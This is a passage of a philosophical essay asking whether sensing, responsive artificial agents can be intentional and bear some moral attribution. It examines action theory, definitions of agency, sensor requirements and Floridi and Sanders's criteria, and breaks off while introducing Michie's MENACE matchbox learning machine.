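# Whether artificial agents that sense and respond to their surroundings can be intentional in a non-human sense

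## Two meanings of "intentional" and the argument from sensing to moral agency

An artificial agent is a manufactured system, physical or purely software, that takes in information from its environment and acts on it. Examples include a warehouse robot with a camera and a program that reads share prices and places orders. The people who build such systems and the philosophers who write about them disagree over whether any of the systems are intentional and whether the systems themselves can do right or wrong. Some of that disagreement is about machines, but some of it arises because the word "intentional" has two meanings.

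### Aboutness and purpose

In everyday English, an intention is what someone has set out to do, or their purpose in doing it. Philosophers also use a technical noun, intentionality, for the property of being about something, as the belief that it is raining is about the rain. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind, on this view, to a bow that can aim its arrows at different targets. The target need not exist. A reader can admire Sherlock Holmes, whereas a physical act such as kissing requires a real person. Brentano also made the much stronger claim that all mental states have intentionality and that nothing else does.

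A person can believe that dinosaurs died out long ago without ever acting on that belief. The belief has intentionality because it is about dinosaurs, but it involves no intention. Every intention, however, has intentionality, since an intention to buy milk is about buying milk. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, treats intentions as examples of aboutness alongside beliefs and judgements, with no special status despite the similarity between the words "intention" and "intentionality".

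Evidence that something in a machine is about the world is therefore not yet evidence that the machine has a purpose. A robot's map may in some sense be about a room, but this would not show that the robot intends to cross the room. Johnson relies on this distinction in *Computer systems*. Johnson grants that computers have intentionality, which comes from the people who design and use them, but denies that they have any "intendings to act". These two claims seem contradictory if the reader has only one meaning of "intentional" in mind.

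Words, maps and fuel gauges are about things but are not minds, which is a problem for Brentano's stronger claim. The usual fix, which Speaks describes, is to distinguish original from derived intentionality. A fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank only because people built it and read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Original intentionality is not derived in this way from other things that have intentionality, and a defender of Brentano can say that only minds have it.

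Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper on large language models, compares a thought with a thermometer reading. A person sees a dog in a yard and thinks, "There is a dog in the yard." If there is no dog, the person is mistaken. A thermometer shows "22°C". If the room is much colder than that, the thermometer is faulty, but it has not made a mistake about anything, because the figure has meaning only for the people who designed the device and read it. Keshet follows the philosopher John Searle in calling the thought's aboutness "intrinsic", where Speaks uses "original".

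Speaks and Keshet define original intentionality slightly differently, and the difference matters for machines. Speaks defines it by where it comes from, while Keshet adds that the state must mean something to the subject who has it. If a robot's own collisions gave it an internal state that stood for obstacles, and no engineer had given the state that role, the state might well meet Speaks's definition. It is much less clear whether it would meet Keshet's, because the example doesn't establish whether anything means anything to the robot.

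The thermometer example also suggests that sensing alone is not enough for intentionality. A thermometer is little more than a sensor with a display. The air changes the sensor's state and the display changes with it, but if Keshet is right, the reading still gets all its meaning from people.

### What makes an event an action

The purposive meaning of "intentional" belongs to the theory of action, where most discussion starts from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person can truthfully reply, "I did not know I was doing that."

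An action is intentional only "under a description", because one action can have many descriptions and the person doing it may know of it under some but not others. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) gives the example of Oedipus, who with a single blow intentionally strikes a man and unintentionally strikes his father.

Davidson turned this into a test of agency. His example, in a 1971 essay reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001), is spilled coffee. A man who tips out his cup on purpose, wrongly thinking it holds tea, does not spill the coffee intentionally. He is still the agent, because the same event is intentional under another description, "spilling the contents of the cup". If someone jiggles his hand and causes the spill, it is not intentional under any description, so it is not his action.

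In a 1963 essay, Davidson also argued that when people act for a reason, a "primary reason" causes their action. A primary reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind (a desire, a sense of duty, a passing fancy) and a belief that this action is of that kind. His argument is about what "because" means when we say that someone acted because of a reason. A person can have a reason for an action and do it, but not for that reason. To adapt one of his examples, James may want to please his mother and know that going to church would please her, but go for the music. Davidson's explanation is that the wish to please his mother did not cause him to go.

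The standard account of action combines these two ideas, so that an event is an action if it is intentional under some description and the agent's reasons cause it. Anscombe does not accept the causal condition, and summarizes her point as "A motive is not a cause at all." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* therefore distinguishes a standard conception, which Anscombe and Davidson share, from a standard theory, which adds the causal condition.

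A well-known difficulty for the theory is that the mental state must cause the movement in the right way. Davidson imagines a climber who intends to loosen his grip on the rope to be rid of the man hanging from it. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens by itself. The right mental state has caused the right movement, but he didn't loosen his grip intentionally.

All this makes machine agency doubtful before anyone has examined a machine. If actions need reasons as their causes, and reasons are made of beliefs and desires, then a robot arm that swings has acted only if the robot has beliefs and desires. Johnson sets the matter out as five conditions on an action open to moral evaluation:

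- The agent has an internal mental state, made up of beliefs, desires and an intending to act.
- The agent's body moves in some way.
- The internal state causes the movement.
- The movement has an effect in the world.
- The effect falls on someone whom it can harm or help.

Johnson thinks that computers easily meet the last four conditions. Their internal states change, these changes produce outward events, and a signal from a computer can turn off a life-support machine. But they fail the first condition, in Johnson's view, because they have no mental states, and even if someone could construe them as having some, they would still lack the freedom from which an intending to act arises.

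The strength of this objection depends on what it takes to have a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on agency contrasts two answers. Daniel Dennett holds, roughly, that ascribing beliefs is appropriate wherever it yields successful predictions, which leaves no obvious reason to deny them to machines. Realists require internal states that actually have the right contents, and it is far from obvious that any machine has such states. Davidson was stricter, and held in 1982 that only creatures with language have beliefs, which at the time excluded all machines as well as dogs. Now that programs hold long conversations, his criterion excludes machines less clearly, unless producing apt sentences falls short of having a language.

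Anscombe's test for intentional action is a question, "Why did you do that?", rather than a list of mental causes. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach "strikingly social". A conversational program can answer the question with a reason, so the test may seem easier for artificial agents to pass. But Anscombe also requires that people know what they are doing without observing themselves. A program's reply could express that kind of knowledge or only have the form of a reason, and we cannot tell which from the reply alone.

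### From sensing to moral judgment in four premises

One argument might offer a way past the obstacle. It starts from the fact that machines clearly take in information and respond to it, and builds from there toward moral agency.

1. Agency requires responsiveness to an environment through sensors.
2. Some artificial agents respond in this way and learn from the results.
3. Responding and learning of the right kind amount to intentionality in an artificial sense.
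4. That sense is enough for some moral attribution.

The conclusion is that some moral attribution is appropriate for some artificial agents. A sensor here is any part of a system, such as a camera or a microphone, through which the state of the environment changes the system's state. A moral attribution is any judgment that a system is an agent whose acts can be right or wrong, that it is blameworthy, or that others can wrong it. These judgments are very different, and the word "some" in the fourth premise leaves open which of them the argument would support.

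The first premise states only a necessary condition, so it can rule out candidates but can't show that any of them qualifies. Trees, for example, respond to light, but as Himma points out in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, they grow leaves without performing any act. The other three premises could still be true if the first were false. Because the third premise specifies learning "of the right kind," the argument succeeds only if the learning that machines actually do is of that kind.

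The main doubt about the first premise is that deciding and doing a sum in one's head are things people do, and neither seems to require a sensor. Davidson is willing to count both as actions.

The second premise is open to doubt because a system may do all its learning before anyone puts it to use and only respond afterwards. *Robots*, by Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü, describes a robot from their own laboratory that shows how a system can respond without learning. It has a camera above its gripper, detects objects, takes spoken commands and talks back. The robot is clearly responsive, but the description does not say that it learns from the results of its actions.

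The thermometer example is an objection to the third premise, because a system's states may change in elaborate ways and still be about things only because people interpret them that way. Keshet applies this objection to language models, arguing that training teaches them to predict the next word from statistical regularities in text. This account of current systems leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs of its own, a scoring procedure grades them, and the grades are used to change the model. Keshet may still be right about the meaning of the outputs, but Keshet's argument would have to account for this kind of training, which looks much more like learning from results.

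The doubt about the fourth premise is that a state can be about the world without its owner being answerable for anything. Keshet holds that moral responsibility requires commitments that agents can recognise as their own and either stand by or repudiate. Someone who deliberately deceives another person has made such a commitment, though a bad one, while someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure has not. This requirement is demanding, but it applies to responsibility. The fourth premise requires only some moral attribution, and one weaker than responsibility might still be justified.

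### Intentions of an artificial kind

The third premise speaks of intentionality "in an artificial sense", and it is fair to ask whether that phrase means anything. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü, who work on computing and robotics in Sweden, offer the most direct explanation. Artificial intelligence, as they define it, is the ability of a machine to accomplish tasks that people have traditionally thought to need human intelligence. It is not the same phenomenon as human intelligence, though it can produce the same specific behaviour. They define artificial morality on the same pattern, and they expect learning machines to become so advanced that people will readily ascribe intentions to them. These would be "artifactual" intentions, and they would come in degrees, as artificial agency and artificial responsibility do. (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf show a similar caution by writing learning* and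 intentionality* with a star.)

The comparison with artificial intelligence helps up to a point. A machine that wins at chess has won, whatever went on inside it, so defining intelligence by performance loses little. Intention may not work that way. When a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, people want to know whether the nurse meant to, because the performance alone does not tell them what to think of the nurse. The talk of degrees is also imprecise. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü tie an agent's artificial capacities to the type of agent it is, but they give no scale for ranking one machine's intentions above another's.

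Second, they reply to critics who say that machines lack the necessary mental states. They argue that we also ascribe intentionality to humans from their behaviour, since we have no access to the inner workings of human minds, and that we have much better access to the inner workings of computers. This is a good complaint about double standards, because anyone who demands proof of an inner state from a robot should explain why they don't demand it from other people.

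Even if we infer intentionality from behaviour, it does not follow that intentionality consists in that behaviour. Doctors infer an infection from a fever, but the fever is not the infection. The remark about access can also weaken the argument. If engineers can look inside a machine, they have evidence besides its behaviour, and that evidence might count against calling the machine intentional as easily as for it.

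Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü also switch between the two meanings. They predict that people will ascribe *intentions* to learning machines and conclude that such machines will then meet the mental condition for responsibility, which they give as *intentionality*. The step from intention to intentionality is sound, since every intention is about something. But their remark about human beings defends the ascription of intentionality, and a machine could have intentionality without intending anything, just as someone can believe in dinosaurs without intending anything. Their argument requires machines to have purposes, but their evidence may show only that machines have states that are about something.

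The proposal is more plausible than this suggests because they want it to support so little responsibility. They distinguish a classical view, on which a responsible agent is a proper target of praise and blame, from a pragmatic one, on which responsibility is a social mechanism for getting more good behaviour and less bad. They adopt the pragmatic view and take as their model organisations such as those in aviation and nuclear power, which assign tasks, expect errors and treat them primarily as something to learn from. A robot in such an organisation could have "functional" responsibility for a task, while its designers, manufacturers and users kept all of theirs. On this view, if the robot did harm, reprogramming that made the system safe again would solve the problem, and nobody would need to decide whether the robot had deserved blame.

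## Whether an agent must respond to its environment through sensors

Anyone who gives a robot responsibility for a task, even functional responsibility, treats it as an agent of some kind. The first premise of the argument from sensing to moral agency is that an agent must respond to its environment through sensors. Computer scientists seldom argue for this condition because they usually include it in their definition of an agent.

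### A definition and a very small world

In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their artificial intelligence textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give the best-known definition of an agent. It covers anything that we can regard as using sensors to perceive its environment and actuators to affect it. A person senses with eyes and acts with hands, while a robot may use cameras and motors. A percept is what the agent perceives at one moment. An agent's actions can depend on every percept it has received so far, but not on anything it hasn't perceived. Its behaviour can therefore be described by an "agent function", which assigns an action to each possible history of percepts.

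Their illustration is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A on the left and B on the right. The cleaner perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. Two locations and two conditions make four percepts, so an agent that goes only by the current percept (a "simple reflex agent") needs four rules:

| Percept | Action |
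|---|---|
| A, clean | Move right |
| A, dirty | Suck |
| B, clean | Move left |
| B, dirty | Suck |

An agent that looks up its whole percept history in a table needs far more rows. There are 4 histories of one percept, 16 of two and 64 of three, so a table for histories of up to three percepts has 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 rows. A table for up to ten percepts has 1,398,100. The table for chess would have at least 10^150 rows, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (fewer than 10^80).

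The reflex agent responds only to its current percept, while the table-driven agent also uses earlier percepts. When the reflex agent perceives that B is clean, it always moves left, so once both squares are clean it moves back and forth between them forever. The table can assign "move left" to the history "B clean" and "do nothing" to the history "A clean, then B clean", so the same percept can lead to different actions. Neither agent learns, since the four rules and the 84 rows never change.

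A table agent might also respond to nothing. If all 84 rows contained "suck", the machine would still have sensors and actuators and still fit the definition. The premise therefore has to mean something stronger, that the system would act differently for at least two of the histories it might receive.

### Agents and ordinary programs

Russell and Norvig acknowledge that their definition is broad. They point out that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when given "2 + 2 =", though this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They intend the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

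Franklin and Graesser, in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, want to distinguish agents from other programs. They object that every program is an agent if receiving input counts as sensing, producing output counts as acting, and the environment is whatever provides the input and receives the output. They define an "autonomous agent" as a system that is part of an environment, and that senses and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later.

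A payroll program takes in data and produces output, but it fails this test because its output does not normally affect what it takes in next, and because it runs once and then lies idle until someone calls it again. A spell checker that a writer runs on a document usually fails too, but one that corrects errors as the writer types might pass. A thermostat passes because the heat it switches on changes the temperature it measures. Franklin and Graesser accept this as the kind of strange result that definitions produce in extreme cases. On their account, agency also depends on the surroundings, so a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark.

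Requiring that an agent's actions affect what it later senses improves the definition, but the requirement is easy to satisfy. The payroll program would meet it by saving each month's totals in a file and reading them back the next month, since its output would then affect its later input. Franklin and Graesser themselves ask, about a rival definition from IBM, what to say of a payroll program that calls itself on a certain day of each month. If the program did both, only the requirement that an agent have an "agenda of its own" might exclude it, and they allow designers to supply the agenda.

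The same difficulty affects a recent version of the test. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes agentic systems from batch jobs, such as payroll runs, by their persistence, meaning that they accumulate state and experience that influence what they do later. A payroll run's saved totals also persist, though they are a very thin kind of experience. Excluding payroll therefore depends on the paper's other requirements, such as an open environment for which no complete model exists.

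### The case for requiring input

A definition alone doesn't justify the premise, because someone who doubts the premise can choose a different definition. The best argument for the premise is as follows.

1. The state of an agent's surroundings guides its behaviour.
2. The surroundings guide behaviour only if relevant differences in them would make a difference to what the system does.
3. They can make that difference only through some channel by which they change the system's own state.
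4. So an agent needs such a channel, which is to say a sensor.

The third step is hard to dispute. According to the textbook chapter *Agents Situated in Environments*, anything that affects none of an agent's inputs cannot affect its action. (These inputs include prior knowledge and past experience as well as present stimuli.) *A Matter of Time* (2026) supports the whole argument by taking a formal model of an organism and removing the part through which outside disturbances register inside and internal states become control. The remaining system can still produce and maintain its own workings, so it is autonomous in one sense. But it cannot adjust its dealings with its environment to suit different conditions, and the paper concludes that it is not fully an agent. This conclusion follows only if agency includes such adjustment, which is more or less the claim made in the first step.

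Engineering provides apparent counterexamples to the first step. One is the two-square vacuum cleaner with all its sensors removed. It might start in either square, A on the left or B on the right, and there are four possible patterns of dirt, which makes eight possible situations. Suppose it moves right, sucks, moves left and sucks again. The first move always puts it in B, since moving right from B leaves it there. It then cleans B, moves to A and cleans A. The plan succeeds from all eight starting points, even though the machine has perceived nothing.

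Smith and Weld (1998), in *Conformant Graphplan*, call planning without sensory information conformant planning, and note that it often yields useful plans. Timperi, LaValle and LaValle (2024), in *Universal Plans*, go much further, describing a single fixed sequence of actions that a system can carry out without sensing anything and that is guaranteed to solve every planning problem in a category, whatever the obstacles, starting point and goal.

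So success does not require sensors, but it is less clear that the blind cleaner deserves the credit. The sequence works because its author knew that there were two squares side by side and that clean squares stay clean. If there were a third square, the machine would stop with one square uncleaned. Russell and Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own percepts, and they compare such agents to the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle still makes the movements of plugging the nest. The surroundings guided these behaviours earlier, through the author of the plan or through evolution. A universal plan weakens this reply somewhat, because its author needn't know the obstacles or the goal, but must still know what category of problem the plan is for.

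A clockwork toy is like a blind cleaner without the useful plan. It walks across the table and off the edge, and nothing about the table affects its steps. Hardly anyone would call it an agent, and the argument explains why. Winding the key changes the state of the spring, so on a loose enough reading the key is a sensor. But the winding determines only whether the toy walks, and the toy still doesn't respond to the table's edge.

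### Planning without sensation

People are a harder test of whether an agent needs sensors. An accident could leave a woman awake but without any sensation of the world or her own body, and she might pass the time planning how to rearrange her kitchen. Planning is something she does for reasons, and she can do it well or badly, without using any sensor. Yet her plan is about her kitchen, and suits it, only because she once saw the room. If a builder has since knocked down a wall, she can't find out that the plan no longer fits.

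Her case shows that planning does not need present input, but it leaves open whether past input is necessary. In the eleventh century, Avicenna imagined a man created fully formed, floating in the air with his sight veiled and his limbs held apart so that he cannot feel them touch. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm his own existence. Chalmers (2024) observes in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that the floating man is an imperfect example, because he could see if someone lifted the veil. Chalmers therefore describes "pure thinkers", which can think but have never had any capacity to sense.

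Chalmers argues that a thinker without senses is possible. We can conceive of an AI system with no inputs that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes, and he holds that what we can conceive is possible unless something defeats the inference. He considers five theories that might defeat it, which tie all thought to sensation, the environment, tools, the body or movement. He finds that the evidence supports only weaker versions, on which *some* thought has such ties. For example, the concept of red may well be partly sensory, but it is much less plausible that the concept of two is. He admits that these quick arguments are far from conclusive, and thinks it very likely that a human being born with no working senses would never come to think.

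If pure thinkers are possible, the first premise is false as it stands. A pure thinker that decided to prove a theorem and then proved it would have performed two mental actions of a kind Davidson accepts. But its agency would be limited. In Chalmers's account, it could suppose that something outside it causes its thoughts, but it could think of Barack Obama or water only through abstract descriptions. It could not set out to rearrange a particular kitchen. Even a pure thinker has to respond to its own earlier thoughts, since it can't take the fifth step of a proof without keeping the fourth in mind. Some kind of responsiveness may therefore be necessary for all agency, while sensing the environment is necessary only for acting on it in light of its actual state.

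### Whether text counts as sensing

Russell and Norvig list keystrokes, file contents and network packets among a software agent's sensory inputs, so on their account even a program that receives only text has sensory input. They answer the objection that a keyboard and a screen are not a real environment by arguing that what matters is how complex the relationship is between the agent's behaviour, the percepts it receives and the standard of success. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt and can only accept or reject them has a much simpler environment than a program that gathers news from the internet.

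Chalmers separates three elements in the idea of a sense: input from outside, rich experience, and picture-like rather than digital representation. Text clearly supplies input, but it is doubtful whether it supplies either of the others. The first premise requires only input, because the argument for it was about a channel through which the surroundings can affect the agent. If a thermometer sends the message "22°C" to a program, which then opens a window, the program is responding to the temperature just as much as it would if the thermometer sent a voltage. If a person types the message, the route is longer and less reliable, since people can misread or lie, but the temperature still affects whether the window opens. A text channel is therefore a sensor in the sense the premise requires. Whether the text means anything to the program is a separate dispute, in which critics of computer understanding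 have had to consider what real cameras and motors would add.

Some programs that receive text still aren't agents, because they lack a loop rather than sensors. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, defines an agent by a closed loop in which it observes, decides, acts and takes the outcome into account, which excludes a single call to a language model. Franklin and Graesser say that an agent doesn't need anything else to feed it input, which would exclude a chatbot that waits for prompts but include a program that fetches its own web pages.

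In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton draw a similar contrast. Early versions of ChatGPT only reacted to prompts, whereas a later kind of agent, asked to get someone a cinema ticket, may check the listings, read reviews and buy one. They use the term "digital agents" for systems that perceive and act entirely within digital environments, including coding agents such as Claude Code. These are among the most commercially mature AI agents, so requiring physical sensors would exclude many of the systems whose agency people most want to understand.

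A modest condition fits all these cases. To act on its surroundings in light of how they are, a system must receive information about them, or have received it earlier, through some channel, which need not be a physical sense organ. It also needs current input if it is to correct itself as it acts. The system must have received the information itself, because otherwise the beetle and the blind cleaner would qualify through information that came from evolution and the planner.

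A language model that has finished training is a borderline case. Text shaped it much as experience shaped the woman in the example, but people chose the text and ran the training. It seems fair to count the training as the model's own history, because it changed the same system that later acts. Someone who sees training as a kind of manufacture will disagree. Either way, the weaker condition barely affects the larger argument, because artificial agents take in information by definition and so all of them meet it.

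### Sensing without much agency

Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994, quoted in the 2018 blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19*) describes the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, beliefs and desires, but they cannot behave in any way and are not even disposed to.

Strawson aimed his story of the Weather Watchers at the view that wanting something is being disposed to act, and Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story succeeds. According to the blog post, the philosophers Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker reply that the Weather Watchers have no desires, since there is no desire where one can do nothing. That seems too strong. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, gives the example of bereaved people, who want the dead person back even though they see that nothing can be done.

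The Weather Watchers' senses matter more here than their desires. Every shower changes their state, so they are responsive in one way, but no shower leads them to act. A rule of Strawson's, which Milligan endorses, excludes treating them as agents whom circumstances prevent from acting, like a paralysed person, who according to Milligan remains an agent. The rule is that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition cannot include turning that thing into an agent. Otherwise a pile of the right chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, because it would do so if someone organised it into an opera lover.

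However, Strawson denies the Weather Watchers only overt, public behaviour. A Weather Watcher that works out tomorrow's forecast does something in the same sense as a pure thinker proving a theorem. So the story shows that sensing is not sufficient for acting on one's surroundings, but it doesn't show that the Weather Watchers are in no sense agents. Image classifiers are perhaps their nearest real counterparts. Chai and Railton point out that people don't usually consider systems that recognise digits or objects to be agents, since these systems take no actions other than predicting and categorising.

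Adding an action does not help much. A motion-sensitive light detects movement and switches on, and Chai and Railton credit it with the minimal dimension of agency, a disposition to give one of a fixed set of responses to stimuli. They add that single nerve cells have this too and that nobody thinks of either as possessing much agency. Beyond the minimum they list seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

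- **Representation:** detecting and representing the environment, its own state and the behaviours open to it.
- **Goal-directedness:** having or acquiring goals, and using its resources to pursue them.
- **Expectation:** assigning expected values to the available behaviours.
- **Decision-making:** selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of those values or other criteria.
- **Planning and self-monitoring:** forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
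- **Learning:** noticing when outcomes differ from expectations, and revising the expectations.
- **Autonomy:** exercising the other six more or less without outside control.

An agent is then a point in a space of seven dimensions, and Chai and Railton speak of its "profile" instead of ranking all agents on one scale. A sponge larva has a low profile. It has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room by wandering about, and switches itself on when it detects enough dust, also has a low profile. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent. A grain of sand might trace the same path as the larva, but only the larva's path is best explained by its using outside input and its own resources to accomplish something.

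This account explains why sensing is never enough, since sensing contributes directly to only one of the seven capacities. It is less helpful on where agency begins. The four-rule cleaner detects dirt and selects an action, but it has no expectations, makes no plans and learns nothing, and its only goal is arguably its designer's standard of success. It belongs somewhere between the motion-sensitive light and the robot with the map, but the account gives no threshold for deciding whether it is an agent.

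### Rules that change with use

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) propose a threshold for agency based on how systems process input. They distrust behaviour as evidence because systems with very different mechanisms can behave alike. They argue that any candidate for agency needs some sensory mechanism, and they sort systems into three classes by what happens to input inside them, writing I for the input, R for the output and ε for random noise.

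- **Class I** systems have no memory and pass their input on, perhaps larger or smaller: R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t), where the gain α does not depend on the input.
- **Class II** systems have internal states, so that past input affects the response, but they transform input by a fixed rule T: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t).
- **Class III** systems change the rule as a result of their own activity. The output is R(t) = T_t[I(t)] + ε(t), and after each output an adaptation rule G produces the next transformation, T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t).

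Membership of Class III is their necessary condition for agency, and they say explicitly that it is not sufficient.

The simulation compared one device of each class: a simple thermostatic switch; a memristor, which is an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltage or current; and a memristor with extra variables that slowly adjust its sensitivity to match its recent activity, as receptors in living things do. Each device received an oscillating signal that sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, and the simulation tracked how strongly the device's output followed the input. As the signal sped up, the switch's sensitivity stayed constant, the ordinary memristor's settled to a constant level, and the adaptive memristor's rose markedly.

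The condition excludes the clockwork toy, the motion-sensitive light, the thermostat that Franklin and Graesser accept as an agent, the four-rule cleaner, and the agent with the 84-row table, which remembers its past but never changes the table. A language model whose parameters stay fixed during use seems to belong to Class II, however long the conversation, but one that kept training during use would pass. The sponge larva probably passes, if its receptors adapt as others do. The woman without sensation presumably passes too, since Kagan and colleagues hold that a brain keeps its capacity for agency even when its body cannot carry out its intentions. The Weather Watchers are harder to classify because the adaptation rule applies to a system's outputs, and they have none unless their inner reactions count.

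A weakness of this classification is that the robotic vacuum cleaner's class depends on how its map is described. The robot belongs to Class II and cannot be an agent if the map is information that fixed rules consult, but it belongs to Class III and may be one if the map is part of the rules. The problem is general, because the adaptation rule G never changes in the simplest Class III system. One can therefore always redescribe that system as following a single fixed rule with a larger memory that includes the current T. Russell and Norvig's agent function is a redescription of this sort, since even an agent that learns corresponds to one unchanging table that maps histories to actions.

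Kagan and colleagues would probably answer that they are classifying mechanisms, not functions, and they reject the idea that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference. The drift they measured in the adaptive memristor is real, but that device differs from the ordinary one because it has additional variables that change slowly, and someone has to decide to call the slow variables "rules" and the fast one "memory". Their own examples show how easily such a decision could be made differently. They put classic on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang bang" thermostats, which also only switch on and off, in Class II. Floridi and Sanders, whose criterion of adaptability also concerns rules that change, avoid this difficulty by requiring anyone who applies it to first state the level at which they are describing the system.

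## Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability as the test of an agent

Whether a robot's map is part of its memory or part of its rules depends on how we describe the robot. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, build this into their test. They hold that we can't say whether a thing is an agent until we say which of its features we are considering. Their three criteria, interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, are still in use. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), for example, cites them when discussing what makes a medical AI system an agent.

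### Observables, levels and transitions

Floridi and Sanders explain their method through an overheard conversation. Anne, who may buy the thing they are discussing, says it has an anti-theft device, is kept in a garage when not in use and has had one owner. Ben, who likes to tinker, says the engine isn't the original, the body has fresh paint and the leather is worn. Carole, an economist, says the old engine used too much fuel, the market value is stable and spare parts are expensive. They are probably talking about a car, though it could be a motorcycle or an aeroplane. The three descriptions don't conflict, because they concern different features.

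An *observable* is a precise version of such a feature. It consists of a variable with a definite range of possible values and a statement of what the variable stands for, such as a whole number for the number of past owners. A *level of abstraction* is a finite, non-empty set of observables. One level is lower, or more concrete, than another if it includes all the other's observables and some more. If Delia joins the conversation and considers everything that Anne and Ben consider, her level is lower than either of theirs.

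At a given level, a thing's state is the set of values its observables have at a particular moment. Floridi and Sanders describe change with a *transition system*, a set of states and the transitions between them. An external transition takes input from the environment or gives output to it, and an internal transition does neither. Whether a transition is external or internal also depends on the level. If an observer records a car's speed but not its accelerator position or fuel consumption, the car's acceleration to 60 miles per hour looks like an internal transition. Once the observer also records the accelerator position, the same change is external.

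### Telling a person from an earthquake

Floridi and Sanders begin at a very high level, where an agent is any system that starts a change in its environment, produces an effect there or exerts power over it. A person is an agent at this level, and so is an earthquake. The level records only that something brings about a change, so it has no observable that could tell the two apart. Floridi and Sanders conclude that it leaves out too much, and they add three criteria:

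- **Interactivity:** the system and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its state without responding directly to anything outside, so it must have at least two states.
- **Adaptability:** the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

An earthquake acts on buildings and arguably continues on its own once it has started, but knocking down one building does not change the rules by which it shakes the next.

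Floridi and Sanders's criterion for autonomy requires less than the word usually implies, and less than Russell and Norvig's use of it. It requires only an internal transition, which even a pendulum has. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) paraphrases the criterion as the ability to function without direct external control, but an engineer who shows that a robot works without supervision has shown a different property.

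To show what each criterion contributes, Floridi and Sanders imagine watching various things through an ordinary video camera for about 30 seconds. They find an example for every combination but one:

| Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Rock |
| No | No | Yes | None |
| No | Yes | No | Pendulum |
| No | Yes | Yes | Solar system |
| Yes | No | No | Postbox, mill |
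| Yes | No | Yes | Thermostat |
| Yes | Yes | No | Juggernaut |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Human being |

The juggernaut is the huge vehicle that carries a statue of Vishnu in an annual procession. Only the human being is an agent at this level. The rock would count as interactive if the observer could watch it erode over centuries, but half a minute of film is too short to show the erosion.

Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, considers Floridi and Sanders's examples particularly problematic, and some of them do seem to be mistakes. Their table counts a solar system with no interactions as adaptable, which is impossible if adaptability means that a system's interactions can change its rules. The table also counts the thermostat as adaptable, but Floridi and Sanders later say that a hospital thermostat that monitors patients as well as the temperature is neither autonomous nor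 adaptable. The later verdict is more convincing, because an ordinary thermostat follows one fixed rule. They would count a thermostat as an agent only if it were a "futuristic" one that was autonomous and could regulate its own criteria for operation.

Another of their examples is SmartPaint, a coating whose electrical properties change when the structure beneath it vibrates in ways that may lead to fractures. They say it is an agent if the observer records both the vibrations and the electrical properties, because the paint adapts its state to the data. But changing state in response to data is interactivity, whereas adaptability requires a change in the rules by which the state changes, and nothing in the example suggests one. A bad example doesn't refute the criteria, but confusing interactivity with adaptability matters for the argument from sensing to moral agency, whose second premise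 is that some machines learn as well as respond.

### The matchbox machine

The distinction between a change of state and a change of rule is clearest in a machine that Donald Michie described in 1961. Menace, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position in which it may have to move (positions equivalent by symmetry share a box). Each box contains coloured beads for the legal moves. A human operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and makes the corresponding move.

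When the game ends, the operator adjusts the boxes Menace used (at most five). If Menace lost, the operator removes the bead drawn from each box. If it drew, the operator puts back two beads for each one drawn, and if it won, four.

Suppose a box holds two red beads and two blue ones, and the operator draws a red one. The chance of drawing red was 1/2. If Menace wins the game, the box then holds five red beads and two blue, so the chance rises to 5/7. It becomes 3/5 after a tied game and 1/3 after a loss. Through this simple form of reinforcement learning, successful moves become more likely, and according to Floridi and Sanders, Menace never loses after enough games.

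Floridi and Sanders describe Menace at three levels:

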